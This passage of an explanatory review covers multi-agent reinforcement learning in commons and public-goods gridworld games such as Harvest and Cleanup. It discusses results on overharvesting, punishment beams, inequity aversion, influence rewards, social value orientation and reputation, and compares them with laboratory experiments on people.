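A group that harvests steadily through a 1,000-step episode has a sustainability of about 500. If it collects everything at an even pace in the first 200 steps, its sustainability is about 100. The measure depends only on when the agents collect apples, so a group too unskilled to deplete the apples scores as well as one that deliberately limits its harvest.

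Researchers can usually judge learning in a single-agent task by whether the agent's reward goes up, but this doesn't work in the commons game. All twelve agents can become better at finding and collecting apples and still end up with fewer, because together they exhaust the supply sooner. A peaceful group can also earn the same reward as one whose members constantly shoot each other.

### One agent alone

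Perolat and colleagues first trained a single agent on a small map, where even a player moving at random sometimes takes every apple. The agent's returns rose steadily, and by the end it had nearly learned the best possible route, which keeps the apples growing. A Q-learner can therefore learn to leave apples on the ground when it alone would suffer the later shortage. This doesn't quite establish that each of the twelve agents in the larger game was equally competent, since each had a bigger map to learn and shared it with eleven other learners.

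### Plenty, collapse and recovery

The group of twelve went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naïvety, tragedy and maturity.

Apples were plentiful for roughly the first 900 episodes. The agents wandered about and collected what they came across, and efficiency was near its peak. They found no benefit in the beam and soon almost stopped using it, so peace rose. But sustainability was already falling as they learned to head for the densest patches. The apples survived this phase because the agents were still poor at harvesting.

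After about episode 900, the agents had become good enough to strip the map of apples. When the collapse was at its worst, no apples remained after about 500 steps of a typical episode. At the lowest point, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when they moved at random.

Recovery began around episode 1,500, when the agents learned that removing a rival left more for themselves if apples were very scarce. They then learned to fire when apples were less scarce, and eventually even when they were fairly abundant. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their original levels. Shooting preserved apples because an agent that is out of the game cannot harvest. Each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, so keeping an average of four agents out of play requires 160 hits in an episode.

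Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the beam. These agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and their final sustainability was considerably lower than with it. This comparison is the best evidence that the recovery depended on removing harvesters. If the agents had recovered by learning to harvest more carefully, they should have done about as well without the beam.

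### Does the recovery always happen?

Later experiments suggest that the third phase is less dependable than the second. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the 2017 pattern with deep Q-learning. They then trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that learns only from recent experience. The PPO agents overharvested and never recovered, even with prolonged training and different settings. Caftory and colleagues suggest that once all the agents are greedy, their recent experience no longer contains examples of better behaviour. A Q-learner also keeps older experience in memory, which may help it recover. Both methods used the same rewards, so incentives alone cannot explain why only the Q-learners recovered.

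Q-learning doesn't guarantee a recovery either. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) tested reputation as a remedy for overharvesting and trained ten ordinary deep Q-learners as a baseline. These baseline agents also had the beam, but their harvest peaked at about 67 apples per agent and then fell to roughly 50. Sustainability dropped from about 480 to 260, and neither figure recovered. The agents could see only five squares in each direction, which may have made the beam harder to use well.

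Some depletion may come from poor learning. In *Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo put two self-interested agents on a map with a single apple patch and made the apples regrow more slowly than in earlier versions of the game. Agents trained with PPO or an advanced form of Q-learning repeatedly exhausted the patch. Other agents learned a world model, which predicts how the game will unfold, and used its predictions to choose their actions. When one apple was left, these agents waited for more to grow.

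All the agents played the same game with the same rewards, so the first two groups had a better option that they failed to find. They might have found it with more training, since Ríos and colleagues stopped after 2,000 episodes. But the more successful agents weren't especially peaceful. Their world models also predicted attacks on the other agent, so even in their case it is hard to say how much of the success came from restraint.

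### Territory and inequality

If exclusion protects the apples, an agent that can keep others away should be able to preserve those in its own part of the map. To test this, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. It learned to drive the others out of an area. Generally, apples kept growing there while the other eleven agents depleted the rest of the map. The agent with the beam moved over a smaller area than the agents without it and collected more apples.

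The calculation for the last apple probably explains this. An agent that controls a patch gets all the apples that grow there in the future, so it benefits from leaving some unpicked. In this experiment, exclusion led to restraint only by the agent that excluded others.

In the next experiment, all twelve agents had the beam again, but the researchers varied how easily an agent could defend an area. They built four maps, each with four clusters of apples.

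| Map | Did the first agent to do well keep its lead? |
|---|---|
| Walled regions, one entrance each | yes, but only for a time |
| The same, with one region where apples grow faster | yes, the others never caught up |
| Walled regions with two extra entrances each | no clear lead |
| No walls | no clear lead |

Rewards were more unequal on maps where agents could exclude one another more easily. All the agents had the same abilities, so the inequality came from the map and from which agent happened to learn first. On the second map, the agent that learned first stayed rich for the rest of training.

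### Reading a Schelling diagram

The payoff tables for Gathering covered two players. For larger groups, Perolat and colleagues used a diagram devised by the economist Thomas Schelling. It shows what a player earns from each of two choices, depending on how many other players make each choice.

The four-player extraction game described earlier gives a simple example. Each player takes either 11.5 tokens, the group's optimum, or 18.4, the equilibrium amount:

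| Others who take 11.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player takes 11.5 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| Player takes 18.4 | 8.5 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 18.0 |

Each row plots as a line on a graph. The line for taking 18.4 is higher everywhere, so the equilibrium is at the left end of the graph, where nobody holds back. Both lines rise to the right because when a player takes less, all the others benefit.

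Perolat and colleagues treated the commons game as a choice between two policies, one that fires the beam and a peaceful one that does not, and estimated the returns by simulating different mixtures of the two. After 3,000 training episodes, agents that fired earned more than peaceful agents in every mixture, so the only equilibrium was for all agents to fire. The average return was highest when seven agents were peaceful. Once more than five agents were peaceful, each additional peaceful agent raised the returns of those that fired and lowered the returns of the other peaceful agents.

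The diagram had looked different after 500 episodes, when an additional peaceful agent reduced everybody else's returns, whether they used the beam or not. The rules were the same at both points, but the agents' policies had changed, which in effect changed the game they were playing.

In the extraction game the group does best when nobody defects, but in the commons game it did best with some shooting. Firing the beam therefore can't simply count as defection here, as it did in Gathering. An agent fires for its own benefit, but this also reduces the harvesting pressure on the apples, which helps the other agents too.

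The diagram has a similar limitation to the Gathering tables. It sorts policies by whether they use the beam and does not account for how carefully they harvest. A group of peaceful agents that left enough apples for regrowth might do better than any mixture in the diagram. The experiment cannot show whether such a group would be stable.

### Restraint or exclusion?

Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial-and-error learning may be a powerful way to promote sustainable use of a commons. They note that their agents cannot negotiate or appeal to an authority, and ask how much human sophistication the problem requires. Wu interprets the same experiment differently, arguing that the resource survived because agents excluded their competitors, without any voluntary restraint.

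The two readings differ less on the facts than on what counts as a solution. Perolat and colleagues write, with their own quotation marks, that the tragedy was "solved" by reducing the number of active agents below what the environment could support. They also point out that fishing communities have divided their waters into territories, so people do manage resources by exclusion.

Wu's reading seems to fit the evidence better for the open map where all twelve agents had the beam. In the run without the beam, learning alone did not produce enough restraint. The lone armed agent is a less clear case, since it did hold back within its territory. But a resource that one agent can defend against all others is hardly a commons, and the agents outside the territory kept depleting their own resource.

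The resets are a more serious problem for the optimistic claim. The apples came back at the start of each episode, and the group spent about 600 episodes in the collapse before it began to recover. A collapsed fishery may never come back, so its users cannot count on hundreds of chances to learn from their mistakes.

### People in a similar commons

The commons game was closely modelled on experiments with people, in which regrowth also depended on the density of what remained. In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (2008), Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues had groups of five students collect tokens worth one cent each on a shared computer grid. The students could not talk or punish one another. All 33 groups emptied the grid in the first round, after 82 seconds on average, and then had to watch a blank screen for the remaining minutes of the round. The average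 player collected 180 tokens, compared with about 540 under a sensible harvesting rule.

Some groups then received private plots, either imposed by the researchers or paid for by a majority in a vote. Players could still take tokens from each other's plots, but risked a penalty from the computer. Groups that voted for plots collected 278 tokens per person in the second round, compared with 178 in groups that voted to keep open access. Imposed plots worked about as well as chosen ones. In the third round, when the plots were gone, groups that had used them collected more than in the first round, but their members' shares were less equal. As in the walled gridworlds, dividing up the resource helped protect it, although here a computer enforced the boundaries.

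Talking helped human groups in a way that had no equivalent among the agents. In *TURFS in the lab*, Janssen and Ostrom (2008) found that groups who could talk face to face agreed to divide up the space and harvest more slowly. Without communication, groups depleted the resource rapidly in every round.

Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, compared communication with punishment. Their players, again in groups of five, had four minutes to harvest and could earn up to about 665 tokens as a group. They could chat by text beforehand in some periods, pay one token to remove two from another player in others, and do both or neither in the rest. Groups that started with neither option exhausted the resource in about 90 seconds, and even faster in the second and third periods. Like the agents, they became quicker at harvesting but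 no better at preserving the resource.

Chat raised a group's harvest by about 92 tokens per period, and the benefit lasted after the chat ended. Many groups agreed to wait for a set time before anyone harvested. Fines alone raised the harvest by about 4 tokens, an effect indistinguishable from zero. Fined players slowed down if their group could chat, but otherwise behaved like everyone else. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues suggest that an unexplained fine is hard to interpret because the player cannot tell whether it was for harvesting too fast, in the wrong place or too much.

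The researchers were not sure exactly why the benefits of talking lasted, Janssen wrote in *Science paper*, a post about the study on his website. Janssen and other researchers later made communication costly, and groups still did better with it than without it. Restricting talk also affected the groups' performance more than restricting what players could see of the resource and each other.

Perolat and colleagues replaced the fine with the time-out beam because they considered it more realistic for a punishment to act within the game instead of only on the score. A fined player can keep harvesting at the same speed, so a fine protects the resource only if it changes behaviour, whereas a time-out reduces the harvest even if the target learns nothing from it. This may be why the beam helped agents that could not talk, while fines alone did little for people. Harvest, the 2018 version of the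 game, used fines again.

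## Harvest, Cleanup and inequity aversion (2018)

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), also at DeepMind, introduced Harvest and Cleanup in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In Harvest, agents must hold back so that the apples last, while in Cleanup some agents must do unrewarded work before there are any apples. They wanted to know why groups of people often cope with such problems while groups of self-interested learners do not. They tested an explanation from behavioural economics, which is that many people dislike unequal outcomes.

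### The definition for any number of players

The two-player definition compares four payoffs. With five players and two kinds of policy, the full payoff table has 32 cells, so Hughes and colleagues used a Schelling diagram, which needs only two curves. Let C(k) be the average reward of an agent that cooperates while k of the others cooperate, and D(k) the average reward of an agent that defects while k of the others cooperate. A Markov game with N players, together with a set of cooperating policies and a set of defecting ones, is a sequential social dilemma if:

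- C(N − 1) > D(0): agents earn more when all cooperate than when all defect.
- C(N − 1) > C(0): a cooperator earns more among cooperators than among defectors.
- D(k) > C(k) when k is small (fear), when k is large (greed), or both.

(The published conditions count cooperators inconsistently. Counting only the other players throughout fixes this.)

For two players, C(1), C(0), D(1) and D(0) are R, S, T and P. The 2018 definition drops the requirement that 2R > T + S, so a game can qualify even if the group does best when some members defect. This suits Cleanup, where a division of labour may serve the group better than everyone cleaning. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the group's total reward must rise whenever one agent switches from defecting to cooperating, whatever the others do. *OpenSocialJax*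 still uses the 2018 conditions.

A dilemma is intertemporal if, whatever the other players do, an agent earns the most over the next few steps by defecting. The agent can enjoy the gain for a long time before the damage shows, unlike in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where the gain and the damage arrive in the same round.

### Two games and a fine

Both games have five agents, who each see a window of 15 by 15 squares and earn 1 for every apple they eat.

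In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard away from a river. On each step, more waste has a 50% chance of appearing in the river, until waste covers 40% of it. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up and stop growing when it reaches 40%. Each episode begins with waste just above this level, so no agent can earn a reward until one goes to the river and clears waste with a cleaning beam. Cleaning earns no reward, and while one agent cleans, the others can eat the apples. Cleanup is therefore a public-goods dilemma, or in Ostrom's terms a provision problem.

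Harvest is a commons dilemma. As in the 2017 commons game, the chance that an apple regrows depends on how many apples are nearby, but the maximum is 5% per step, half that of the earlier game.

Agents in both games also have a fining beam. A hit takes 1 from the reward of the agent that fires and 50 from the target's, while a miss has no penalty, so taking an apple is not worthwhile if the chance of being fined for it exceeds 2%. But fining is also a public good, because the agent that fires loses reward at once, while all agents share the apples that regrow when a rival is deterred. A self-interested agent therefore has little reason to fine anyone.

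### Checking that the games are dilemmas

Nobody can work out by hand what a cooperating policy in Harvest looks like, so Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate by preventing them from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they forced some agents to defect by taking away their ability to clean, and encouraged the others to clean with a small reward for the group's success. They then measured what cooperators and defectors earned in groups with different mixes of the two.

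The resulting curves met the conditions in both games. The notes to an open-source version, timf34's *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, summarise them: an individual can almost always gain by defecting, but everyone does worse as more agents defect.

Hughes and colleagues write that the diagrams "prove" the games are social dilemmas. The diagrams prove this for the policies they show, which is enough because the definition refers to particular sets of policies. For the same reason, it was legitimate to use a group reward to help the agents in Cleanup cooperate. But because those agents needed this help, their cooperation is not evidence that a self-interested learner would ever discover how to cooperate. Like the payoff tables for Gathering, the diagrams also leave out conditional policies, such as cleaning only as long as others clean.

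The choice of policies can even change the type of dilemma. *SocialJax* and Willis and colleagues both tested versions of Commons Harvest, a later relative of Harvest. *SocialJax* took its cooperators from groups trained on a shared reward and its defectors from groups trained on individual rewards. On the map without walls, an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated, which makes the game resemble a Stag Hunt. Willis and colleagues' cooperators kept a larger share of their own reward than those in *SocialJax*, and in their diagram an agent always did better by defecting. The maps also differed, so the policies may not account for the whole difference in results.

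There is less disagreement about Cleanup, where both *SocialJax* and *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) identify greed as the problem. In the *SocialJax* version, apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate. With fewer, an agent that stays in the orchard has nothing to eat, so it gains nothing by leaving the cleaning to others.

### Two reasons for failure

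Hughes and colleagues trained their agents with an actor-critic method. Each agent had an actor, the policy that chose its actions, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow. When an action turned out better than the critic's estimate, the agent became more likely to repeat it. The five agents learned independently, and each trained in 24 copies of the game at once.

Trained only on their own rewards, these agents failed to reach a good outcome in either game. *SocialJax* reports a similar failure with PPO. Its self-interested agents earned nothing in Cleanup, while agents trained on a shared reward earned 970. On the open Commons Harvest map, the figures were 67 and 420. PPO could therefore produce agents that clean and agents that leave apples to regrow.

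Hughes and colleagues give two reasons why independent learners find these games hard. One is the collective-action problem, in which an agent that cleans or holds back bears the whole loss but gets only a fraction of the benefit. In Cleanup, it may get no benefit unless others join in. Willis and colleagues note that in the later standard version of the game, waste builds up faster than one agent can remove it. If nobody else cleans, an agent cannot improve its position by starting to clean.

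The other reason is temporal credit assignment, the task of working out which past actions led to a reward. An agent that clears some waste may eat an extra apple much later, after walking back to the orchard and doing many other things. Its rewards also depend on what four other agents did in the meantime. This problem differs from impatience because an agent may value the later apple almost as much as an immediate one and still fail to connect it with the cleaning.

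These reasons correspond to two kinds of failure. In an incentive failure, an agent would defect even if it understood all the consequences. In a credit-assignment failure, the agent would benefit from cooperating but doesn't learn this.

Willis and colleagues came across a clear case of the second kind in a game called Externality Mushrooms. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, divided equally among all five agents, so the eater gets only 0.4. The researchers first trained agents on their own rewards, starting with one player and gradually adding the others. They later trained new agents, also on their own rewards, without this build-up. The new agents ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned little, as one would expect in a social dilemma, while the earlier ones ate more of the mushrooms that benefited the group. When the researchers mixed the two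 policies, an agent was generally better off with the cooperative one.

Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green mushrooms causes the others to eat more of them later, and it shares in those rewards. The agents that ate red mushrooms failed to learn this because the benefit arrived many steps after the choice. An observer who looked only at the rewards per mushroom would have called them selfish, although they were acting against their own interests.

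### A reward with envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues adapted a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to explain behaviour in laboratory games. People in this model care about money, but they dislike earning less than others and, usually to a smaller extent, dislike earning more. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these two dislikes envy and guilt.

In a gridworld, agents eat apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would say little. Each agent j therefore has a running total e_j in which older rewards gradually fade:

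e_j(t) = γλ e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t).

Here r_j(t) is the reward that agent j gets at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how quickly the memory fades. Agent i then learns from the adjusted reward

u_i = r_i − [α / (N − 1)] Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − [β / (N − 1)] Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0),

where both sums run over the other agents. The α term is envy and the β term is guilt. Both can only lower an agent's reward, as *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. Hughes and colleagues tried various strengths and got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

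Suppose that two of the five agents in Cleanup clean and the other three each eat an apple every five steps. Let γλ be 0.975, the decay that Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used in a follow-up with the same two games. A harvester's running total then averages 0.2 / (1 − 0.975) = 8, and a cleaner's is 0. If the harvesters stay level with one another, guilt costs each of them

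(0.05 / 4) × (8 + 8) = 0.2

per step, which cancels the 0.2 it earns from apples. If only one agent cleaned, a harvester eating at the same rate would keep half its reward. If three cleaned, eating would bring a net loss.

Envy is much stronger at these settings. An envious agent in Harvest that has eaten nothing while the other four eat at the same rate loses (5 / 4) × 32 = 40 per step. If it fines one of them, it loses 1 and lowers that agent's running total by 50, which reduces the envy penalty by 10 per step for about 70 steps, even if the target keeps eating as before. Fining rarely benefits a self-interested agent, but an envious agent gains far more from it than it loses.

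### What guilt and envy changed

| Added reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | large improvement | small improvement, with all five agents guilty |
| Envy | no improvement | large improvement, even with one envious agent |

In the groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected many apples. Guilt suits Cleanup because a harvester that is ahead can help the others catch up by cleaning, which makes more apples grow. Hughes and colleagues suggest that agents soon learn this by trial and error. In Harvest, an agent's guilt rises and falls with the changing arrangement of the apples, so it only vaguely indicates when to hold back. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) likewise found that a preference for fairness was too weak to resolve the dilemma in Harvest.

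A single envious agent protected the apples in Harvest by fining agents that overharvested. The fine came soon after the offence, so the offenders could learn from it. In Cleanup, a fine may discourage an agent from eating, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

Envious agents protected the apples by fining others, but each fine took 51 from the group's combined reward. Hughes and colleagues describe the outcome as grossly inefficient, because the group's total reward was far lower than the reward from the apples it ate. They compare this to laboratory games, in which people also waste resources on punishment.

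A short derivation in their appendix offers another explanation for the pattern. Suppose that in the short run a defector earns d and a cooperator earns the smaller amount c. If x out of N agents cooperate, and N is large, a guilty defector's payoff is

d − β(d − c)x / N.

This falls below c once βx / N exceeds 1. Guilt can therefore sustain cooperation only if enough agents already cooperate. Hughes and colleagues say this happens early in training in Cleanup but not in Harvest. Envy instead requires defectors, because without them agents do not learn to fine.

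With β = 0.05, the inequality could never hold in a single-step game, but running totals make it possible. At a decay of 0.975, each apple adds 40 to an agent's running total when summed over all later steps. This raises the effective strength of guilt to 2, so half the group is enough to satisfy the inequality.

In the published NIPS reviews of the paper (2018), one referee questioned the assumption that payoffs change linearly with the number of cooperators. The objection is reasonable for Cleanup, where apples may not start growing until enough agents clean. The same referee first called the results "cherry-picked" because they came from selected games in selected settings, but later raised the paper's score.

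### Delaying the signal

Hughes and colleagues also tested delaying the added reward, which eliminated the benefits of guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest.

The delay barely changes the incentives. For example, a penalty that arrives 20 steps late keeps 82% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99, so an agent that knew all the consequences of its actions would have nearly the same reason to cooperate as before. But a learner is doing something else by the time the penalty arrives. If the delay alone stops it from cooperating, the added reward must have worked partly by making the consequences easier to learn. The added reward penalises a defector now for damage that would otherwise show up much later, and Hughes and colleagues compare it to an early warning system. Duéñez-Guzmán, Hughes and colleagues (2018) put this idea in the title of a related paper, *Inequity aversion improves credit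 assignment in intertemporal social dilemmas*.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the original failure came from poor credit assignment, because a badly timed penalty could do harm even in a game where the agents had no trouble learning from their ordinary rewards. If the guilt penalty comes after an agent has already gone to the river, for example, it may teach the agent to avoid cleaning.

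Later work with Cleanup supports the idea that part of the problem is learning to clean. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) added a small reward for cleaning because agents otherwise took much longer to learn it. Willis and colleagues first trained a single agent with the waste capped, so that any cleaning would make some apples grow. They then added players one at a time, up to seven, with each still learning only from its own reward.

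In a recording of one of these groups, three agents cleaned at the start of the episode, left for the orchard when apples appeared, and returned to the river when the apples stopped growing. Self-interested agents that already know how to clean will apparently do some of it, but these agents still cleaned too little. When Willis and colleagues made them share their rewards, one of the three became a full-time cleaner and the group's total reward rose. The complete absence of cleaning in Cleanup therefore seems to be largely a failure of learning, while the remaining shortfall comes from the incentives.

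### Other agents' rewards

Inequity aversion requires each agent to know how much reward the others receive, so Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe all players' running totals at every step. This is hard to reconcile with one of their arguments against training agents on the group's total reward, that the total may be unavailable for privacy reasons. The assumption is sometimes realistic, since people who fish the same waters can often see one another's catch, but rival companies rarely publish such figures step by step. Some methods don't need this information. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) mentions agents that learn when to cooperate from their own past rewards alone.

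A second objection is that guilty and envious agents are no longer self-interested. Hughes and colleagues' own tests confirm this. In one two-player game, an agent could press a button that sent all its uneaten apples to the other player. Ordinary agents did not press it, while guilty agents pressed it significantly more often, although they could only lose apples by doing so. In another game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, even though they gained nothing from it.

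One referee asked what the research was for. The referee argued that a designer who controls all the agents could train them to maximise their joint reward, and that if the designer controls only some of them, making those agents averse to earning more than others would be unwise because the others could exploit them.

Hughes and colleagues reply that they want to find out which individual dispositions lead human groups to cooperate, and that a joint reward assumes the answer. They add that agents who all receive the same reward can become lazy, because each gets credit for apples it did nothing to produce. *SocialJax* partly supports this argument. In Cleanup, its agents earned 970 with a fully shared reward, but 1,780 when they valued others' rewards half as much as their own. Hughes and colleagues concede the point about exploitation, because guilt produced cooperation only when every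 agent in the group had it.

The researchers set the strength of envy and guilt by hand, so their work does not explain where such dispositions come from. Wang, Hughes and colleagues instead let an evolutionary process choose the added reward. According to the summary in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), altruistic motives did not evolve when selection depended only on an agent's own reward, but could evolve when it depended on the rewards of the whole group.

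## Changing what agents value and how they are sanctioned (2018 to 2026)

Researchers have made many changes to agents that overharvest or free-ride. Some add a motive, such as envy or guilt, to each agent's reward. Others leave the reward selfish and change what the agents can observe or who distributes the harvest. These changes test different explanations of defection. If agents cooperate once their reward changes, they were evidently capable of cooperating, and the original reward either gave them too little reason to do so or was too hard to learn from. If they cooperate with the reward unchanged, the incentives cannot have been the only obstacle.

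A common objection to this work is that the methods build in the cooperation that researchers then report. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for leaving apples can be expected to leave them. The objection is much more damaging to some methods than to others.

### Rewards for influencing others

Natasha Jaques and colleagues proposed a motive that does not mention cooperation at all. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at a conference in 2019, an agent earns extra reward when its action changes what another agent does. To measure influence, the method asks what the other agent would have done otherwise:

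1. Agent A takes an action a, and a model predicts how likely agent B is to respond with each of its own actions b.
2. The model repeats the prediction for every action a′ that A could have taken instead.
3. Averaging these predictions, weighted by how likely A was to take each action, gives p(b), B's expected behaviour when A's action is unknown.
4. A's influence reward is the distance between the prediction for the actual action and that average: Σ p(b | a) ln [ p(b | a) / p(b) ], summed over B's actions.

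Suppose A is equally likely to clean the river or stay in the orchard. B then harvests with probability 0.9 if A cleans and 0.5 if A stays, so the average is 0.7. A earns 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12, if it cleans and about 0.09 if it stays. If B's behaviour did not depend on A's, both numbers would be zero.

The bonus thus hardly favours cleaning in this example, and an agent could also earn it by getting in another agent's way. Even so, Jaques and colleagues found that groups with the influence reward collected more than ordinary learners in both Cleanup and Harvest. In one Cleanup group, an influential agent moved only when going after apples, so a second agent could tell from its movement that there were apples outside the second agent's own view.

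The objection about built-in cooperation is weak here. The better explanation is that rewarding influence encourages agents to behave in ways that others can interpret, which suggests that part of the original failure was poor coordination. But results with the influence reward can't show how large that part was, because the reward also changes what the agents value.

### A target for sharing

Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, describes how a person weighs their own outcomes against other people's. Kevin McKee and colleagues gave it to learning agents in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Each agent compares the rewards in its group by means of an angle,

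θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

and has a target angle that expresses its preference. *SocialJax* includes a version in which the agent learns from

U = r − w |θ_target − θ|,

where r is its own reward and w is the strength of the preference. If an agent earns 2 while the others average 1, its angle is arctan(0.5), about 27° or 0.46 radians. An agent with a target of 45° misses it by 0.32 radians, so with w = 1 its reward falls from 2 to 1.68. If the others also earned 2, it would keep the full amount.

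*SocialJax* trained groups in which all agents had the same target. Their returns were:

| Target angle | Open Commons Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 80 | 0.02 |
| 22.5° | 69 | 0.06 |
| 45° | 68 | 51 |
| 67.5° | 238 | 1,060 |
| 90° | 255 | 1,411 |

In Harvest, returns were slightly lower with a target of 45° than with a target of 0°. This may be because the formula does not penalize agents for ruining the resource together if they all strip the apples at the same speed. They then earn equal returns, so their angle is exactly 45°.

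The formula has the opposite weakness at 90°, where an agent meets the target by earning nothing while others earn something, whether or not its sacrifice helped them. In open Harvest, groups with the 90° target left more apples on the map than groups trained on a shared reward (38 against 24) but collected fewer (255 against 420). *SocialJax* attributes this to agents avoiding apples so that others can have them. An observer who judged cooperation by the apples left would rank these groups above the more successful ones.

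The cooperation at 90° is largely built in, since each agent's target is to put others first. In both games, most of the improvement came between 45° and 67.5°, which is more informative because it shows how strong the preference has to be before it changes the outcome.

### Combining altruism and fairness

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines concern for the other agent's reward with a dislike of unequal rewards. (The paper appeared in 2026 but uses the layout of a 2022 conference, and its comparisons are with older methods.) For two agents, the combined preference is

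u = [ αx^ρ + (1 − α)y^ρ ]^(1/ρ),

where x is the agent's own long-run reward and y is its partner's. A lower α makes the agent more altruistic. At ρ = 1 the formula is a simple weighted average, and lower values penalise inequality.

In Cleanup, the researchers used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, which gives the agents an extreme preference. If each agent earns 5, both value the outcome at 5. If one earns 10 and the other nothing, the agent with nothing values the outcome at about 1.7, and the agent with 10 values it at only 0.02. Such agents therefore place very little value on an arrangement in which one cleans and the other eats.

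The researchers compared these agents with three alternatives in a two-player Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. They trained ten pairs of each kind.

| Reward | Pairs in which both agents cleaned | Cleaning per step | Group reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Group's reward | 0 of 10 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
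| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Agents trained on the group's reward (second row) have no conflict of interest, and they cleaned almost as much as the altruistic and fair agents. They still earned about 40% less, because one agent did all the cleaning and the pair got fewer apples for the same amount of work. By these figures, about two thirds of the gap between the selfish pairs and the best pairs remains without the conflict of interest. That part looks like poor coordination, although better training might also have improved the group-reward agents.

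Selfish agents also cleaned in every pair, unlike the larger groups of self-interested agents in *SocialJax*. With only two players, a cleaner keeps a larger share of the rewards its cleaning makes possible, and each agent's cleaning has a greater effect.

The Harvest experiment is weaker evidence because all the methods were run with the same single random seed. The altruistic and fair pair collected 0.72 apples per step, against 0.58 for the group-reward pair and 0.49 for the selfish pair. The selfish and inequity-averse pairs had peaked at about the new method's final result before they learned to deplete the apples. As in the 2017 commons game, the difference arose after the agents had become good harvesters.

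### Reputation and gossip

In the altruism-and-fairness method, each agent must know how much the others earn. With reputation, agents instead observe how others behave. In Wu's gossip experiments, each agent rates every agent it sees from −1 to 1, then averages its ratings with those of agents within a certain distance. The distance can be zero, which keeps ratings private, or large enough to cover the whole group.

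Each agent then learns from its ordinary reward plus its own reputation, which is a recent average of the group's opinions of it. In Harvest, fixed rules determine what counts as good conduct:

- Eating one of the last two apples in an observer's view lowers an agent's standing, and leaving such an apple alone when standing next to it raises it.
- If an observer sees no apples at all, it lowers its opinion of everyone in view.
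- Firing the time-out beam at an agent in good standing counts against the agent that fires, while firing at one in bad standing does not.

With reputation, agents collected more than 110 apples each per episode, compared with about 50 for the baseline. The reputation rules reward the restraint that Harvest requires, so the objection that cooperation was built in is hard to answer. The bonus is also large, since a perfect reputation adds as much reward on every step as eating an apple.

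The effect is even clearer in Wu's other game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which 15 agents meet in random groups of five. Mutual cooperation gives a reward of 2, and defecting on cooperators gives 3. Once reputations have settled, a cooperator among cooperators gets 2 + 1 = 3 and a defector gets 3 − 1 = 2, so defection, always the better choice in the original game, becomes the worse one. Agents with reputation cooperated in about 95% of rounds while the baseline agents always defected, but one could largely have predicted this by calculating the rewards on paper.

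This objection does not apply to the comparison between gossip distances, because the rules of good conduct were the same at every distance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, distance made little difference to cooperation, probably because agents met so many others directly. In Harvest, wider gossip led to larger harvests and better sustainability, and agents aimed the beam more accurately at those with bad reputations. Sharing opinions across the whole group also made rewards less equal, perhaps because everyone targeted agents with bad reputations. Gossip over a short distance kept most of the benefit without the added inequality.

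This comparison is limited because the reputation used in the reward is averaged over the whole group in every version, so the group's opinions affect learning even in the "private" version. The agents also always share their true opinions, although a self-interested agent would have good reason to disparage a competitor.

### Learning what to punish

Wu decided in advance which behaviour deserved disapproval, but the agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) learned this from the punishments they observed. All agents could see who punished whom and in what circumstances, but they did not share their rewards or policies. Each agent used these events to train a classifier, a small model that sorted behaviour into approved and disapproved. The agent then received extra reward for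 punishing in line with the group's pattern.

Shared norms did emerge in these groups. Vinitsky and colleagues built in the motive to enforce a norm but not the norm's content, so the objection applies only to the motive. But a group can converge on a norm that does it no good, because agents learn to punish whatever the others already punish. They therefore also studied when the norms helped.

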